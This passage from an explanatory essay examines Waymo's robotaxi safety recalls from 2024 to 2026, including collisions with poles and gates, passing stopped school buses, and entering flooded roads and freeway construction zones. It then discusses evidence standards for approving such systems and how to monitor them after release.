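| Failure | Cars recalled | Last car updated | Report filed | Published evidence that the fix works | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a utility pole | 672 | 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 | "Fully-validated", no figures | Not known |
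| Hit gates and chains | 1,212 | 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 | Likelihood "significantly reduced", no figures | Not known |
| Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | "Successful validation", no figures | Yes |
| Entered a flooded road | 3,791 | Restrictions only, 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | None for a final fix | Not known |
| Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 | 2 July 2026 | None | Yes |

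In all four cases with a software fix, Waymo filed the report after every car had the new software. NHTSA therefore approved none of these fixes in advance. Two committees at Waymo made the decisions.

The utility-pole crash happened in a Phoenix alley where, according to The Robot Report, wooden poles stood at road level. An empty Waymo car hit one at 8 mph while pulling over. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that the perception software had given the pole a low "damage score" and that the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. The score apparently estimates how much harm a collision would do, so that the car does not brake for a plastic bag. If so, a feature that prevents needless braking also kept the car from braking for a real obstacle. Waymo changed both the score and the map. Even if no more cars hit poles, that would not show which change had worked,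 or whether a car would avoid a pole missing from the map.

Waymo took longer to deal with collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 between December 2022 and December 2024, or about two every three months. The last happened on 11 December, during the seven weeks when Waymo was installing the final update, and the report doesn't give that car's software version. Waymo decided on the recall about four months after the installation ended. If the update had been useless, about 2.7 collisions would have been expected in those four months at the old rate, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 7%. Four months without a collision would therefore have been decent evidence that the update worked, and stronger evidence if the fleet had grown, but the report doesn't record whether any collisions happened in that time.

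NHTSA closed its investigation of these and other incidents in July 2025, citing the two recalls (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the agency had 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes. It had also found that the cars seemed to have trouble entering construction zones.

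### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began stopping and then driving on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. An older feature made the car move if it was blocking a bus. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, so the car drove past.

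The report links 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks to this fault. NHTSA estimated that Waymo drove roughly two million miles a week, so that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. To have a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once before release, Waymo would have needed about 3.5 million miles of similar driving during the school term. Road tests before 20 August would have fallen mostly in the school holidays, which may be why they didn't reveal the fault.

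Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car did the same dangerous thing as before, but because of a person's mistake, which the software fix could not have prevented. Whether this was a recurrence therefore depends on whether failures are classified by behavior or by cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that another car passed an Austin bus on 25 March.

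In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can only issue a citation if somebody records the offence.

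### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved its information about planned closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo updated the software to correct both problems and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

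The new software apparently kept cars out of closed lanes for about three months. Eight incidents then occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo had released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. That update seems to have failed within three days. However, in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV describes an incident with three cars on 5 November. If the two accounts describe the same three cars, the failure came before the update, but more likely they were separate incidents.

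Waymo stopped all its freeway driving and recalled 4,488 cars, with no final remedy ready. It filed a second recall at the same time, for cars that responded wrongly to people directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished the update for that recall on 6 November, so it is too soon to judge the update.

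Every car runs the same software, and several may drive down the same road on the same night. The seven cars of 18 May are therefore better counted as one failure, like Stanley's laser stalls, although seven cars among construction workers are more dangerous than one.

Many of these fixes also concerned what the car did after a correct detection. In the clearest case, the flooded-road recall, the car detected the water, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. A better detector would not have prevented this, just as a better laser would not have kept Sandstorm from hitting the fence posts.

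### Whether to approve a system with unseen failures

Waymo releases its cars in limited areas, watches them, and corrects what goes wrong. A spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology as it spreads to harder environments. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The argument is that a known fault in one situation should not outweigh a large overall benefit.

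The UN rules also combine limited operation with monitoring, but only after an authority has examined the safety case. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, supports the rules as a beginning. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) warns against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

Philip Koopman thinks the school-bus cases show that a company's word is not enough. By his count, Waymo had "two failed fixes" by the time the NTSB opened its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he writes that either the fault had always been there and Waymo had failed to notice or correct it, or it was new and the miles driven with earlier software had not predicted how the new software would behave. Waymo's recall report shows that the fault was new. It arrived with the August release, after the company had passed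 100 million miles in July 2025.

Koopman's proposals include federal driving tests for high-risk situations and a system like the points on a human driver's licence, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating in the conditions where they occurred. A reader commented under the essay that everybody breaks traffic rules daily, and asked whether a few rare weaknesses weren't worth accepting for many fewer deaths. That is a reasonable argument for allowing robotaxis, but a much weaker one for letting them drive past school buses while the company works on a fix. Austin's school district had asked Waymo only to stay off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused, even though the restriction would have reduced the overall benefit only slightly.

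Waymo says its cars were already better than human drivers around school buses, but Koopman's rough estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car, so the average driver is not a high standard. Under the UN and British rules, the comparison would be with a careful and competent driver, who would have waited.

A group of software-reliability researchers at City University in London has long argued for stronger evidence before release. In 1993 two of them, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that testing, past experience and good engineering practice each fail to show that software fails as rarely as the most demanding targets require, and that combining them helps but is still not enough. An authority that sets such a target therefore has to refuse approval, accept a weaker target, or demand a design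 that depends less on the complex software.

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby worked out in 2012 how the last option could help. Suppose a complex system fails on a proportion *p* of the occasions when it matters, and a much simpler backup has a probability *q* of containing any fault at all. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is then no more than

*p* × *q*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 100, their product is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is safe here because a backup with no faults, unlike a second detector, never fails at the same time as the main system. But the value of *q* has to be believable. Engineers might prove that a speed limiter has no faults, but they could hardly do so for a lidar detector, which will always miss some dark, low objects.

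Robin Bloomfield, also at City, and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of safety case. It requires developers to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. "The remote assistant might answer wrongly" would have been a useful defeater for the claim that Waymo's cars would now wait for school buses, but someone would have had to think of it.

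The main argument against demanding more evidence is that waiting also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND calculated in 2017 that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save more people over the long run than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Their calculation assumes that the cars are safer, which the reliability researchers say is hard to establish. Waymo's record on serious crashes has made that objection much weaker for the kinds of driving the record covers, but the objection still applies to freeways, new software and deaths.

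Release with restrictions seems defensible for common, mild failures, because monitoring reveals them quickly and with little harm. It is a poor way to find a fault that would kill someone the first time it mattered. For those faults, approval has to rest mostly on the argument from design, and if that argument is too weak, the only defensible option is to keep the car out of the conditions where the fault would matter.

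### What to watch after release

Phantom obstacles are easier to notice than missed ones. When a car reacts to a phantom obstacle, it brakes or swerves, passengers complain, and sometimes another vehicle hits it from behind. Rear-end collisions brought sudden braking by Zoox's robotaxis to NHTSA's attention. A missed obstacle may leave no trace, because if a car passes 20 cm from a rock it never detected, its log looks the same as on an empty road.

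| Indicator | Mainly reveals | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking where later readings show clear road | Phantom obstacles | The object may have moved away |
| Other vehicles hitting the car from behind | Phantom obstacles | Depends on how closely people follow |
| Distance at which the car first detected each object | Late detections | Leaves out objects it never detected |
| One sensor detects an object and another doesn't | Both | Leaves out objects that every sensor missed |
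| Bumps, scrapes and collisions | Missed obstacles | Arrives after the harm |
| Police, bus cameras and bystanders | Both | Works only where somebody is watching |

The distance of first detection is probably the most useful of these, because it can get worse long before a car hits anything. Readings improve as a car approaches an object, so engineers can use the close readings to check the distant ones. For Stanley, a rock that appeared on the laser map at 10 m but not at 25 m would have counted as a late detection, even if the car steered around it.

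Official reporting is also biased towards events that cause damage. US rules require companies to report crashes, which is how NHTSA learned of the collisions with gates and chains. But none of the school-bus incidents in the recall report caused a crash. Koopman points out that Austin documented its cases mainly because its buses carry cameras, while Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six, but this difference is weak evidence of where the cars drove worse.

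Two independent lists can give a rough idea of how many cases are missing from both. Suppose a company's search of its logs finds 20 illegal passes, bus cameras record 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The company found 10 of the cameras' 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all cases, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 25, so 5 are on neither. If conditions such as fog hide cases from both, the true number is higher.

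A company should choose its limits before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For a car like the imagined successor to Stanley, they might look like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| More needless swerves than the safety case allows | Return to the previous software, if its record of missed obstacles was no worse |
| First detections closer than the stopping distance | Lower the speed until the car can stop in time |
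| The failure that a fix was meant to prevent happens again | Keep out of those conditions until engineers find the cause |
| The car hits something that no sensor detected | Stop driverless operation wherever such an object could appear |
| Monitoring data stops arriving | Treat it as a failure |

A lower speed limit helps only if the detector works at short range and the road allows slow driving. A car doing 25 mph on a freeway is itself a hazard, so Waymo had to withdraw from freeways.

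A single recurrence can be enough evidence to withdraw a fix if it comes soon after release. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a fix works, and they expect the failure about once every ten months if it does and three times a month if it doesn't. A recurrence after three days lowers their confidence to about 29%. A first recurrence after a month lowers it only to about 85%, because the failure would probably have recurred sooner if the fix didn't work.

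Someone must also have the authority to act on the signal. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving in April and May, but in November the DMV acted before the company stopped. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, so someone outside the company will examine its next fix for California's freeways.

Withdrawing thousands of cars at once is also dangerous, because a car that stops in place may block a lane or an ambulance. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the UN rules, according to a list of draft amendments on GlobalAutoRegs.
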